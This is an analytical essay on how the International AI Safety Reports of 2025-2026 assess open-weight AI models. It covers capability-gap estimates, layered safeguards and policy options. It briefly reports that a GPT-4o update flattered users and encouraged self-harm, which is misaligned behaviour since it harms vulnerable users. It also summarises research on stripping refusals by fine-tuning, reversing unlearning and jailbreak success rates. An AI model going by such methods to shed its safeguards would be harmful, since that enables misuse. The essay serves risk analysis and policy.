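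The Second Key Update's claim about abuse imagery goes further than the 2025 Report, which said only that open release had increased the creation of such images. The Update makes no comparable claim about biological weapons or cyberattacks. The phrase "shifting the risk landscape" therefore covers both the capability gap, which researchers had measured, and a change in risk, which they had not measured for most threats.

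For the size of the gap, the Second Key Update cites Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 and a November 2024 study by Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation. The Epoch study was already a year old. Epoch had published a much lower estimate four weeks before the update, but the update does not cite that estimate for this claim.

### How researchers turn test scores into months

Researchers measure the gap in months by giving open and closed models the same test and finding when a closed model first matched the best open model's score. Epoch's 2024 study found open models about a year behind, as Time reported, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. The result depends heavily on the test, and the study's estimates ranged from 5 to 22 months across tasks, according to *Beyond the Binary*.

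Epoch now combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, describes how it works. The tests cover coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and tasks that a model carries out as an agent. Epoch uses item-response theory, a statistical method also common in school examinations, to estimate the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model at the same time. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. In its simplest form, the theory predicts:

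expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%, and a model one unit better should score 73%. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

Comparing models' release dates converts a gap in points into a gap in months. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 in the data that Epoch AI published in May 2026. That is above GPT-5, which was eight and a half months old when Kimi K2.6 was released, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and was five months old. Going by these scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was between five and eight and a half months behind.

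But the scores are estimates, and Epoch gives a range of 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6. To allow for this, Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of those calculations. Under this rule, the average gap from January to May 2026 was four months. It would have been six if Epoch had simply required the open model to score higher.

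The lenient rule suits someone who worries about misuse because it shows when open models may have caught up, but it is a poor guide to when they definitely have. The average gap in the same period was 8 points, about as much as OpenAI gained in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

### Why estimates run from a few months to a year

Several other estimates of the gap appeared around the time of the update. On 30 October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap at 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a range of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks new releases, uses a different index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

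| Estimate | Gap in months | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2024 | About 12, or 5 to 22 depending on the task | Separate tests |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3.5 | Average since January 2023, on Epoch's index |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | 4 to 8 | Other organisations' data |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule | Average since January 2026, on Epoch's index |
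| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Almost 10 in December 2024, later about 2 to 3.5 | Record-setting open models on the day of release |

The apparent fall from a year to a few months in the first two rows must come mostly from the difference in method. The October 2025 average starts in January 2023, so it includes the period in which Epoch's earlier study found a lag of about a year.

For example, Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 after 16 months, but on Epoch's index it was also level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. The best closed models had gained only about four points in the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When closed models improve that slowly, a small difference in scores can change the estimated gap by more than a year.

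The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. On the Artificial Analysis index, DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, was level with Claude 3 Opus, which had come out almost ten months earlier. On Epoch's index, it scored higher than the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then six months old.

Epoch gives two reasons why its estimates of the gap may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. And the leading closed-model companies do not always release their best models, so outsiders may be comparing open models with weaker closed ones.

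People sometimes also quote Epoch AI's figure of a seven-month gap, but that figure compares Chinese models with American ones rather than open-weight models with closed ones. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, and OpenAI has published open weights.

The Second Key Update's description of the average gap as "less than a year" was safe in November 2025, and probably too cautious. The update also says the gap had shortened over time. That fits the evidence for 2024 and 2025, but the evidence for early 2026 is mixed. Epoch described its four-month average as slightly larger than its previous estimate, while the tracker based on the Artificial Analysis index showed open models staying close behind.

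### The releases that narrowed the gap

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model only four months earlier, with o1-preview. A newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page described R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

According to *Beyond the Binary*, the gap widened again within months of R1's release, when OpenAI and Anthropic released much better closed models, and DeepSeek's May update then brought R1 back within close range. The table shows how the gap changed after that, using Epoch's scores from May 2026. Epoch revises its scores as test results come in, so only scores from the same edition are comparable.

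| Open-weight model | Released | Score | A leading closed model at the time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, updated version | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | o3, 147.3 | 5.1 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | Grok 4, 147.4 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 140.8 | Grok 4, 147.4 | 6.6 |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 145.6 | GPT-5, 150.0 | 4.4 |
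| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | 6.0 |

Qwen3 came closest, with a difference well within the uncertainty of the scores. Thirteen days later OpenAI released GPT-5, and the difference grew to more than four points. The gap therefore varied widely around its average of a few months, and an estimate made in July 2025 would have been quite different from one made in August.

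OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is weaker evidence of a narrowing gap than its reputation suggests. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* described that summer's open reasoning models as "knocking on the door" of the most advanced closed ones, based on reported test results. That description fits Qwen3 much better than gpt-oss on Epoch's index, where gpt-oss scored slightly below the R1 update. However, few test results for gpt-oss were available at first, and its score is still uncertain.

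The main contribution of gpt-oss may have been wider access, because it runs on a single data-centre chip. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips are further behind, though Epoch found in August 2025 that they matched the best AI systems within a year.

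### How long defenders have

Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous capability today, such as finding serious flaws in hospital software. If the developer's safeguards work, defenders have until an open-weight model catches up to prepare. The figures below are for a defence that takes six months to put in place and one that takes ten.

| Capability gap | Six-month defence | Ten-month defence |
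|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months late | 7 months late |
| 7 months | Ready with 1 month to spare | 3 months late |
| 12 months | Ready with 6 months to spare | Ready with 2 months to spare |

The difference between "a few months" and "less than a year" can therefore decide whether a defence is ready in time. This also depends on defenders starting on the first day. If testers need two months to recognise the danger, a seven-month gap leaves only five months, and the six-month defence is also late. The developer can give defenders more time by warning them before it releases the closed model.

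How long defenders have before an attack depends on more than the capability gap. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes three delays: the lag between releases, the time people need to switch to a new model, and the time they need to turn a capability into an attack or a defence. Attackers may take weeks to adopt a new open-weight model, which gives defenders longer. But an attacker who can get round the closed model's safeguards doesn't have to wait for one. The paper recommends that anyone who claims a restriction "buys time" say whom it delays, what else those people could use, and which protections others can put in place meanwhile.

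The relevant gap is also specific to the dangerous skill and may differ from the gap in general ability. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in 2026.

OpenAI released GPT-5 with extra biological safeguards in August 2025. By April 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 had a higher score on Epoch's index, which measures general ability. Kimi K2.6 may not have been as useful for biology, but if biological ability advances with general ability, OpenAI's precaution gave the world roughly eight months before a comparable model was available without enforceable safeguards.

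The Second Key Update also counts 12 companies with a Frontier AI Safety Framework, a policy on how a company will test and control its most capable models. The list includes OpenAI and Meta but not Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu, the four companies that built most of the leading open-weight models of 2025. By the update's count, the companies most likely to close the capability gap therefore mostly had no such framework. The frameworks are largely voluntary, so having one does not guarantee that a company will test and control its models as described.

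### The layers that disappear on release

No single safeguard is reliable, so developers combine several, an approach the Second Key Update calls "defence-in-depth". The update compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a harmful request succeeds only if it passes through a hole in every slice. The update describes four layers of safeguards, and releasing a model's weights affects each one differently.

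| Layer | Examples | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Removing dangerous material from the data, training the model to refuse | Stays in the weights, but users can change it |
| Deployment | Filters on questions and answers, checks on the model's reasoning, limits on what it can do | Disappears unless the user keeps it |
| Monitoring after deployment | Usage logs, marks that identify a model or its output | The developer loses the logs. Some identifying marks may survive |
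| Resilience of society | Patched software, emergency planning | Stays, and has to stop more |

Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Say that 100 people make a dangerous request. Refusals stop half of them, filters stop 80% of the rest, and monitoring stops half of those who remain:

100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5 people succeed

When the weights are public and the filters and monitoring are gone, 50 of the 100 people succeed. If they also remove the refusals, all 100 do. The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, which overstates the closed model's protection. The Second Key Update cites research in which attackers defeated several layers by designing an attack for each.

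Developers can hide a watermark in a model's weights, and researchers are learning to tell whether one model is a fine-tuned version of another. These methods can help investigators find out which model someone used after harm has occurred, but they do little to prevent it.

In April 2025, outside testers found that an update of the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not roll back.

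The update does not cover resilience, which the 2026 Report does. This is a gap in its account of open weights, because resilience is the only one of the four layers that users of a downloaded model cannot remove.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Once a model's weights are public, the remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the model. *Open Technical Problems*, by Stephen Casper of MIT and his co-authors, says that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. The realistic aim is to make this so expensive or difficult that few people manage it. Researchers can therefore compare safeguards by how much retraining each withstands.

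| Safeguard | Retraining it withstood | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | In one earlier study, ten examples were enough to undo it | Already part of ordinary training |
| Unlearning | Fewer than 100 examples could reverse it | Extra training, and a risk of damaging useful knowledge |
| Changing how the model represents harmful ideas | Often reversible by people who can fine-tune, with no figure in the update | Similar to unlearning |
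| Filtering the training data | More than the others, with no figure in the update | Under 1% of training compute in one study, and the loss of harmless documents |

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. The Second Key Update cites several papers showing that fewer than 100 examples can reverse it, so the finding doesn't depend on one weak method. This suggests that the methods mostly hide the knowledge, because a model that had lost a field of science would probably need far more than 100 examples to learn it again. The Interim Report had warned in 2024 that unlearning was often not robust.

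Tamper-resistant training similarly aims to make later attempts to give a model harmful abilities work poorly or require much more effort. The Second Key Update discusses it together with unlearning and reports the same weakness in both. These methods may still deter someone with little skill or data, but a defence that fails after 100 examples adds almost no work for a skilled group.

With filtering, the developer removes dangerous documents before training, so the model never learns from them. Someone who wants the missing knowledge has to find suitable material and teach it to the model, which is harder than uncovering knowledge that is already there. According to the Second Key Update, recent evidence suggests that filtering can "more robustly prevent misuse of open-weight models". The update cites *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by Kyle O'Brien, Casper and others.

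Filtering the training data seems relatively inexpensive. According to Casper and colleagues, O'Brien's team filtered its data in several stages, using less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The 2025 Report estimates that Gemini cost $191 million to train, and 1% of that would be under $2 million. But the percentage may not hold for much larger models, because nobody yet knows whether they need more thorough filtering. The method also discarded many harmless documents. And a developer may discover a mistake in the filter only at the end of a long training run, and might then have to retrain the model from the beginning.

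Filtering training data has worked better on whole fields of science than on narrow scientific topics or simple behaviour such as offensive language. Two studies greatly reduced what models knew about topics relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI's milder filtering of gpt-oss had little effect, which suggests that results depend on how the filtering is done. Developers often do not publish how much data they removed, so outsiders cannot easily tell why one attempt succeeded and another failed.

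Filtering training data is a promising safeguard for biology but a poor one for cyberattacks, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge of software flaws. A developer who removed that knowledge would make the model worse at writing code, which is the most valuable work it does for paying customers. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using a dangerous document that a user finds elsewhere and gives to it.

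The Second Key Update concludes that technical safeguards for open-weight models "remain immature", citing a paper by Casper and colleagues. That paper is not independent of the update, since Casper was in the update's writing group and his co-authors included Bengio and one of the interim leads for the 2026 edition. But his co-authors also included Elizabeth Seger and Rishi Bommasani, who had taken different sides in the earlier debate about openness, and staff of Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute. The available safeguards therefore seem inadequate even to people who disagree about whether to release weights.

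### How much safer closed models are

Weak safeguards on open models add risk only if safeguards on closed models work better. The Second Key Update reports that skilled attackers, given ten attempts, got past models' safeguards about half the time, although the rate had been falling slightly.

The figure comes from results that AI developers reported for models released between April 2024 and July 2025, one of which, Llama 3.3 70B, has open weights. The underlying study was a public competition in which entrants made more than 60,000 successful attacks on AI agents. The competition did not measure how often people get help with biological weapons from models such as GPT-5, where the developers had added their strongest safeguards.

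If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 50% rate over ten attempts would mean a chance of about 6.7% for each one:

1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

An attacker with 50 attempts would then succeed about 97% of the time, compared with about 19% for one whose account the developer closed after three. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and some requests are harder than others. But the calculation shows that imperfect refusals can still be useful if someone monitors how the model is used. Nobody monitors a downloaded model, and an attacker can try as often as they like.

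The finding means that, for skilled attackers, open and closed models differ less in risk than the update's highlight on open weights implies. The open model's remaining advantages for them are privacy and reliability, because the developer has no record of its use and cannot block a working method with an update.

The difference is larger for people without such skills. A closed model's refusals may well stop them, but they can download an open model that someone else has already altered. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The update's 50% figure is for "sophisticated attackers", so it is little guide to the risk from less skilled users, the group studied in novice uplift research.

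The difference may also be growing. The UK AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but for some kinds of malicious request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as they had needed for another model released six months earlier. If the safeguards on closed models keep improving at anything like that rate, publishing a model's weights will add more risk than it did in 2025, even if the capability gap stays the same.

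## February 2026: the second full report moves open weights into risk management

In November 2025, the Second Key Update found open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, with safeguards that were still immature. Ten weeks later, the 2026 Report returned to the subject in Section 3.4 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, pp. 132–137). The section is about two pages shorter than its January 2025 predecessor but cites about 60 works, nearly twice as many.

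Open weights are less prominent at the front of the 2026 Report than they were in the Key Update. The narrowing gap was one of the Key Update's six highlights, but it is not among the seven notable developments since January 2025 that open the 2026 Report. The executive summary does have a short paragraph on open-weight models, which it says "pose distinct challenges".

### Why the section moved

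The section on open weights moved from the end of the chapter on risks in the 2025 report to the chapter on risk management in the 2026 report, where it comes between technical safeguards and societal resilience. Earlier in that chapter, Bengio and colleagues list a developer's release strategy among the ways to reduce risk, because a staged release or access through an interface leaves more options if someone misuses the model. On this view, the move makes sense because a developer who publishes the weights is choosing which safeguards to give up.

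The move is poor evidence that the report's assessment of how dangerous open models are has changed in either direction. The foreword and introduction describe other changes to the edition but do not explain this one. The reason is most likely editorial. The report's narrower scope shortened the risk chapter, and the remaining sections are arranged by type of harm: malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. Open release is not a type of harm, so it no longer had an obvious place there.

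The report also treats open weights as an aid to risk management. Its section on technical and institutional challenges says that better open-weight models may let more researchers study how highly capable AI behaves.

One drawback of the move is that someone who reads only the chapter on risks will find just scattered remarks about open weights, mostly under cyberattacks, biology and fake content.

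### The benefits, and when they may outweigh the risk

Most of the benefits in Section 3.4 were already in the 2025 Report, including savings on training and the chance to adapt models to neglected languages. Bengio and colleagues now cite a language model for Irish as a working example of such adaptation. They also add privacy, since people who run a model on their own device don't have to send sensitive data to another company.

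The claim about access is stronger than before. The 2026 report calls open weights "critical for enabling global majority participation in AI development", where "global majority" means roughly the people of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Its only citation for this is a book chapter on open source AI as a public good. Like the 2025 report, it gives no figures for how many people in poorer countries use open-weight models or what they gain.

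After listing these benefits, the writers come closer to a verdict than in any earlier edition. They say the benefits "may outweigh the additional risk of releasing weights openly", but they limit this in two ways:

- It applies to models that are "not capable enough to be dangerous".
- It depends on the risk tolerance of the relevant decision-makers.

The first condition makes the statement almost true by definition, since a model that isn't dangerous adds little risk. The second suggests that the writers do not mean zero danger, because tolerance would then be irrelevant. An invented example shows how it can matter. A model would bring benefits worth 100 units, with a 2% chance of harm worth 3,000 units. One government counts harms and benefits equally, and another counts each unit of harm twice:

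First government: 100 − 0.02 × 3,000 = 40

Second government: 100 − 2 × 0.02 × 3,000 = −20

The governments agree on every fact about the model, yet the first would favour release and the second would oppose it.

Section 3.4 does not specify how capable a model must be to count as dangerous, or who should decide. Whether a model counts as dangerous can also change after release, as people apply newer techniques to models they have already downloaded. According to the 2026 Report, gains in capability increasingly come from such techniques.

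The passage also leaves open whether the risks of releasing a dangerous model outweigh the benefits, though the report's advice on testing, described below, appears to lean toward the view that they do.

### Safeguards, recall and stolen weights

Bengio and colleagues say that safeguards are "much easier to remove" from open-weight models than from closed ones, and cite nine works on how people remove them. One, from 2024, reports removing the safety training from Llama 3 in minutes. Another shows that fine-tuning can defeat safeguards in GPT-4, but because GPT-4 is a closed model, this doesn't show that safeguards are easier to remove from open models.

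The report adds that many users will lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards, and that the main concern is highly motivated attackers. This understates the problem, because one skilled person can publish an altered model for everyone else to download. Later in the section, the report suggests that hosting sites such as Hugging Face adopt terms of service that let them remove models modified for harmful purposes.

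They call removal from these sites a "significant barrier" to many casual malicious users, citing only the Hugging Face page of a model called GPT-4chan.

The section says leading closed models are less than a year ahead of open-weight ones, citing DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The caption to its chart gives the gap as about one year. The difference is small, but it would matter to defenders who need ten months to prepare. Epoch AI had estimated a much shorter gap of 3.5 months in October 2025.

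A box in Section 3.4 covers the theft of closed models, which the 2025 section mentioned only briefly. A thief would not have the reputation, customers or legal duties that restrain a company. Data centres may be unable to keep out the most capable attackers, such as well-funded states. The writers knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They expect some security improvements to be fairly quick, but others, such as securing the supply of hardware, would probably take years.

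The possibility of theft slightly weakens the case against open release, since criminals could get the weights even if developers keep them private. But a thief has reason to keep stolen weights secret, while a public release gives them to everyone at once.

### Special requirements or special exemptions

Near the start of Section 3.4, Bengio and colleagues ask whether some open-weight models should meet special requirements, such as more rigorous testing before release, or receive special exemptions, such as from rules on reporting to regulators. They cite one work for the question, the 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues that set out the six-step method for assessing marginal risk.

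The writers do not stage a debate, but the rest of the section contains material for both sides. Three of its points support stricter treatment:

- Attackers can retrain a downloaded model, so a test of the version the developer publishes may miss what it can be made to do.
- The developer cannot undo a release.
- Once the weights are public, it is hard to tell legitimate uses from malicious ones, so evidence of a mistake may be slow to appear.

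The case for exempting open-weight models rests on their benefits. If open weights are the main way for poorer communities to take part in AI development, rules that discourage developers from publishing them could harm those communities most, because they have the fewest alternatives. Outsiders can also examine an open-weight model, which makes some reports to a regulator less necessary. The 2026 report describes both benefits but does not draw these conclusions about regulation.

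A government could combine the two options by exempting small, weak models from paperwork while requiring extra tests for the most capable ones. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, already makes a similar distinction. Its safety framework sorts models into four risk levels, and the 2026 Report's summary mentions possible open source release only for the lowest. Meta's framework rules out releasing any model rated high risk.

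Later in Section 3.4, the report partly answers the question. It says that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers of open-weight models "should not release models without ...". The evaluation should include the usual tests for closed models and additional ones that account for fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. This is unusually direct for a series that makes no policy recommendations. Although this is advice to developers rather than a proposed law, the report accepts the main argument for special requirements, that open-weight models need more testing than closed ones.

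Elsewhere in the chapter, however, the report says that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that failing to find risks does not mean the risks are low. It also finds no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. A developer could therefore follow the advice, run poor tests and publish a dangerous model in good faith.

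A duty on the original developer also would not cover everyone who later changes the model. According to Section 3.4, it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

### How the wording changed

The table compares Section 3.4 with the corresponding section of January 2025.

| Subject | January 2025 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
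| Removing safeguards | "Easier" for open models | "Much easier" | Firmer |
| Undoing a release | "Generally not reversible" | "Irreversible" | Firmer |
| Testing before release | Precautions advised at every stage | No release without evaluating risks, including extra tests | Firmer |
| Marginal risk | "High-level consensus" that it should be the test | "One approach" | Softer |
| Outside scrutiny | Helps to find and correct flaws | Makes finding flaws more likely, but "not guaranteed" | Softer |
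| Removal from hosting sites | "Sufficient barrier" to many casual misusers | "Significant barrier" | Slightly softer |
| Market concentration | A "key evidence gap" | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Watermarks | Robust requirement "currently infeasible" | Discussed only in other sections | Moved |
| Sexual abuse images | Open image models significantly increased their creation | Not mentioned | Dropped |
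| Private data | Not mentioned | Users can keep data on their own devices | Added |

Experiments in 2024 and 2025 repeatedly showed that people could remove safeguards cheaply, which supports the firmer wording on safeguards. The change in wording on reversibility is only stylistic, because nobody could recall a downloaded model in 2025 either.

The 2026 Report omits market concentration and drops the separate section that the 2025 Report had on the subject. This does not mean that researchers had settled the question. The 2026 Report mentions only "commercial" benefits, especially for people and organisations with fewer resources. It also drops the claim of "strong benefits" for competition, which the 2025 evidence did not support.

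The 2026 report moves watermarks to its sections on fake content and technical safeguards, where it says that skilled people can remove a watermark or deceive a detector, especially when the model is open-weight. This is milder than calling a watermark requirement infeasible, and it fits experiments in which some watermarks partly survived retraining. But Section 3.4 omits the 2025 report's useful warning to policymakers about rules that nobody can enforce for downloaded models.

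The omission of sexual abuse images, the best-documented harm from open release in 2025, is harder to explain, because the 2026 Report still has a section on AI-generated sexual content despite its narrower scope. In that section, the Report says malicious users can bypass the safeguards of open-weight models, but it does not say that open release increased the number of images. Neither section suggests that the earlier finding was wrong.

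The second full report also dropped the phrase "shifting the risk landscape", which the Second Key Update had used to describe the effect of the narrowing gap. This is an improvement, because the phrase went beyond the evidence.

### Marginal risk becomes one approach among others

The softer wording on marginal risk probably reflects the difficulty of using the method more than a loss of expert support for it. Bengio and colleagues still cite the main documents behind the 2025 consensus claim, including NTIA's report and the paper from the Carnegie meeting, and they cite no survey showing that opinion had shifted. They also cite a 2025 workshop paper on baselines, *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*, and remark that estimating a release's effect on risk is complex and depends on the context.

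The definition also changed. The 2025 report compared an open release with closed models or existing technology, while the 2026 report compares it with "existing models or other technologies", which includes open-weight models already in circulation. The baseline therefore rises as developers publish more capable models, as it does under NTIA's test.

That makes the "boiling frog" problem more serious. Section 3.4 repeats the warning without using that name, but it leaves out the 2025 Report's solution, which was to set a stable limit on tolerable risk.

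Some companies do nearly the reverse and define their risk tolerance in terms of marginal risk, according to the chapter's table of risk management methods. Their limit then rises whenever a competitor publishes something more dangerous.

### The evidence gaps

The key evidence gap in 2026 is whether technical measures against the misuse of open-weight models work in practice, whereas in 2025 it was the effect of open release on competition. Bengio and colleagues note that major developers have begun to use such measures, but that researchers still struggle to test how robust these measures are.

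According to the report, removing harmful material from the training data can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. The report does not explain how the researchers measured effectiveness.

The evidence on fine-tuning is less encouraging than the report's summary of it. The report says that people can disable safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples, and cites two papers. According to its title, the second paper describes disabling them with ten benign examples. If harmless data can disable safeguards, a company that offers fine-tuning as a service cannot rely on screening customers' data for harmful content.

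The 2026 Report's section on technical safeguards goes further, saying there are "fundamental limitations" to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard open-weight models. The 2025 Report had called the available methods nascent, and the Second Key Update had called safeguards immature. Both words suggest that more research might solve the problem, while "fundamental" suggests that part of it will remain. Section 3.4 is more cautious and calls the effectiveness of safeguards against real attacks uncertain.

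Other gaps in the 2026 Report also affect decisions about open release:

- Researchers cannot yet turn test scores in biology into estimates of how likely an attack is.
- They disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes people with existing expertise more efficient.
- They cannot say with confidence how much of the observed rise in cyberattacks is due to AI.
- They have little evidence on which measures would make society more resilient to AI misuse.

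The 2025 Report had also found that most research did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models. Section 3.4 omits this finding but does not cite a body of new studies that fills the gap.

### Biological tools that anyone can download

Section 3.4 is mostly about general models such as chatbots. In the chapter on risks, Bengio and colleagues give figures for AI tools trained on biological data, which scientists use to predict or design proteins and other molecules. Most of these tools are open-weight. In a 2025 study by Webster and colleagues, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. The share of leading tools with both properties is therefore:

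0.23 × 0.615 ≈ 0.14, or about one in seven

Another study looked for safeguards in 375 biological AI tools and found them in only 3%, or about 11.

The rating for misuse potential reflected both what a tool could do and how accessible it was, so openly available tools were more likely to receive a high rating. The sample may also have been small. The 2026 Report gives no counts, but 8 out of 13 is 61.5%, and 13 out of 57 is 23%. A rating of potential is not evidence that anyone has misused a tool. AI-generated designs often fail, and scientists have to test them in a laboratory to find the ones that work.

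Still, by these figures, developers had already published many of the tools that researchers worry about most. Google DeepMind restricts its protein designer, AlphaProteo, to selected researchers, but ConoDL, a tool for creating toxins, is open-weight. A rule that covered only large chatbots would not apply to such tools.

Chatbots may make these tools more dangerous by making them easier to use. General AI agents can now operate specialised biological software for someone who could not do so alone, although the report found little research on how much this helps. If it helps a lot, the risk from an open biological tool will depend partly on whether people can operate it through a chatbot that lacks safeguards.

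The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes a difficult choice for governments, which can restrict open biological tools or support their development for medicine and other beneficial purposes. It recommends neither.

### Biological and cyber misuse of general models

The evidence on how much chatbots help people do harm had changed since January 2025. Bengio and colleagues report an uplift study in which AI without the relevant safeguards helped participants substantially more than the internet alone did. The participants worked on harmless tasks that stand in for steps in acquiring a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues also say that earlier studies are outdated and that the participants in those studies may have been unrepresentative.

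The new result comes from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude 4 models. It is directly relevant to open release because someone who downloaded an equally capable model and removed its refusals would get similar help, but Section 3.4 does not cite it. The report describes the evidence on uplift as mixed and says that larger studies are needed. The Anthropic result is stronger evidence that a capable model without safeguards can help with such tasks than that any open-weight model of 2025 could.

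The International AI Safety Report 2026 finds strong evidence that criminal groups and state-linked attackers use AI in cyberattacks, but leaves open whether AI has made attacks more frequent or severe overall. In November 2025, one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80% to 90% of the work in an intrusion. According to the report, AI was not known to have carried out a real attack from start to finish without people.

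The report's clearest statement about open weights here is that attackers can use them entirely offline. Security researchers have found experimental malware that, while running, requests code from an AI service to help it avoid antivirus software. The provider can stop this by closing the attacker's account. An attacker who built a model into the malware would avoid this risk, but the report judged the models of 2025 too large to build in. Small open-weight models have been improving quickly, so this obstacle may not last.

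The 2026 Report's cyber assessment was out of date within months. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two closed models released in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had shown some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. AISI described the open release of highly cyber-capable models as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The limits the 2026 Report described on what AI could do in an attack therefore apply to 2025 and are not a basis for decisions about later releases.

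### When nobody can stop misuse at its source

Section 3.5, which follows the one on open weights, is about societal resilience, the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. It hardly mentions open weights, but it matters more for them than for closed models, because defences outside the model still work after someone has removed its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues give examples for each function:

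| Function | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA and check who is buying | Organisations require a second proof of identity at login and look for weaknesses |
| Absorb | Health services detect outbreaks early and trace contacts | Organisations isolate infected systems and keep essential ones running |
| Recover | Governments stockpile vaccines, antibiotics and equipment | Organisations restore their systems from offline backups |
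| Adapt | Countries strengthen international biosecurity rules | Organisations report incidents so that others can learn from them |

This approach suits open weights because it does not depend on which model someone used. In DNA screening, for example, a supplier can refuse to make a dangerous sequence whether the customer used a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

Resilience is much weaker against sexual abuse images. For AI-generated media, the report suggests teaching people to judge content critically, detecting fakes and issuing corrections. Like watermarks, these measures can expose a fake, but that does little for its victim. The report's most relevant suggestion is legal liability for people who make or spread such content.

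The report also warns that evidence on whether resilience measures work against AI misuse is sparse, and that companies have little reason to pay for them because the benefits are spread across society. Britain's AI Security Institute offered grants of up to £200,000 each, and at most £4 million in total, for projects to protect societal systems. Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The largest pledge is $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation for several causes, including technical solutions for resilience, but the report does not say how much is for those solutions.

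AI can also strengthen these defences, for example by speeding up vaccine development, but one study cited in the report suggests that attackers already have the advantage in biology. Resilience is therefore worth building before capable models become freely available, but it can't be relied on to make their release safe.

### Which governments backed the report

According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of the Expert Advisory Panel. The countries include China, India, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, but not the United States. When the report came out, Bengio confirmed that the US had declined to back it. American officials had commented on earlier drafts.

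It is unclear whether the US government objected to the report's content. The US had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, so the decision may have been part of a broader withdrawal from international bodies. Nothing public connects the decision to the section on open weights.

The US absence probably had little effect on the text, since no government had to approve the wording. It matters more for what governments do with the findings, because the US is home to the companies with the most capable closed models and to important publishers of open weights, including Meta and OpenAI.

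China nominated a panel member, but no Chinese developer appears in the 2026 list of industry reviewers. Zhipu was on the 2025 list. Bengio and colleagues name DeepSeek and Alibaba as particularly important providers of open-weight models, yet neither is listed as a reviewer. Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face reviewed the 2026 edition, so companies with an interest in openness had a chance to object.

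Backing the report did not commit a government to any position on open weights. India, which hosted the summit where the report was presented, came closest to stating one when its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called "responsible openness of AI models" essential in a foreword. The British minister's foreword does not mention the subject.

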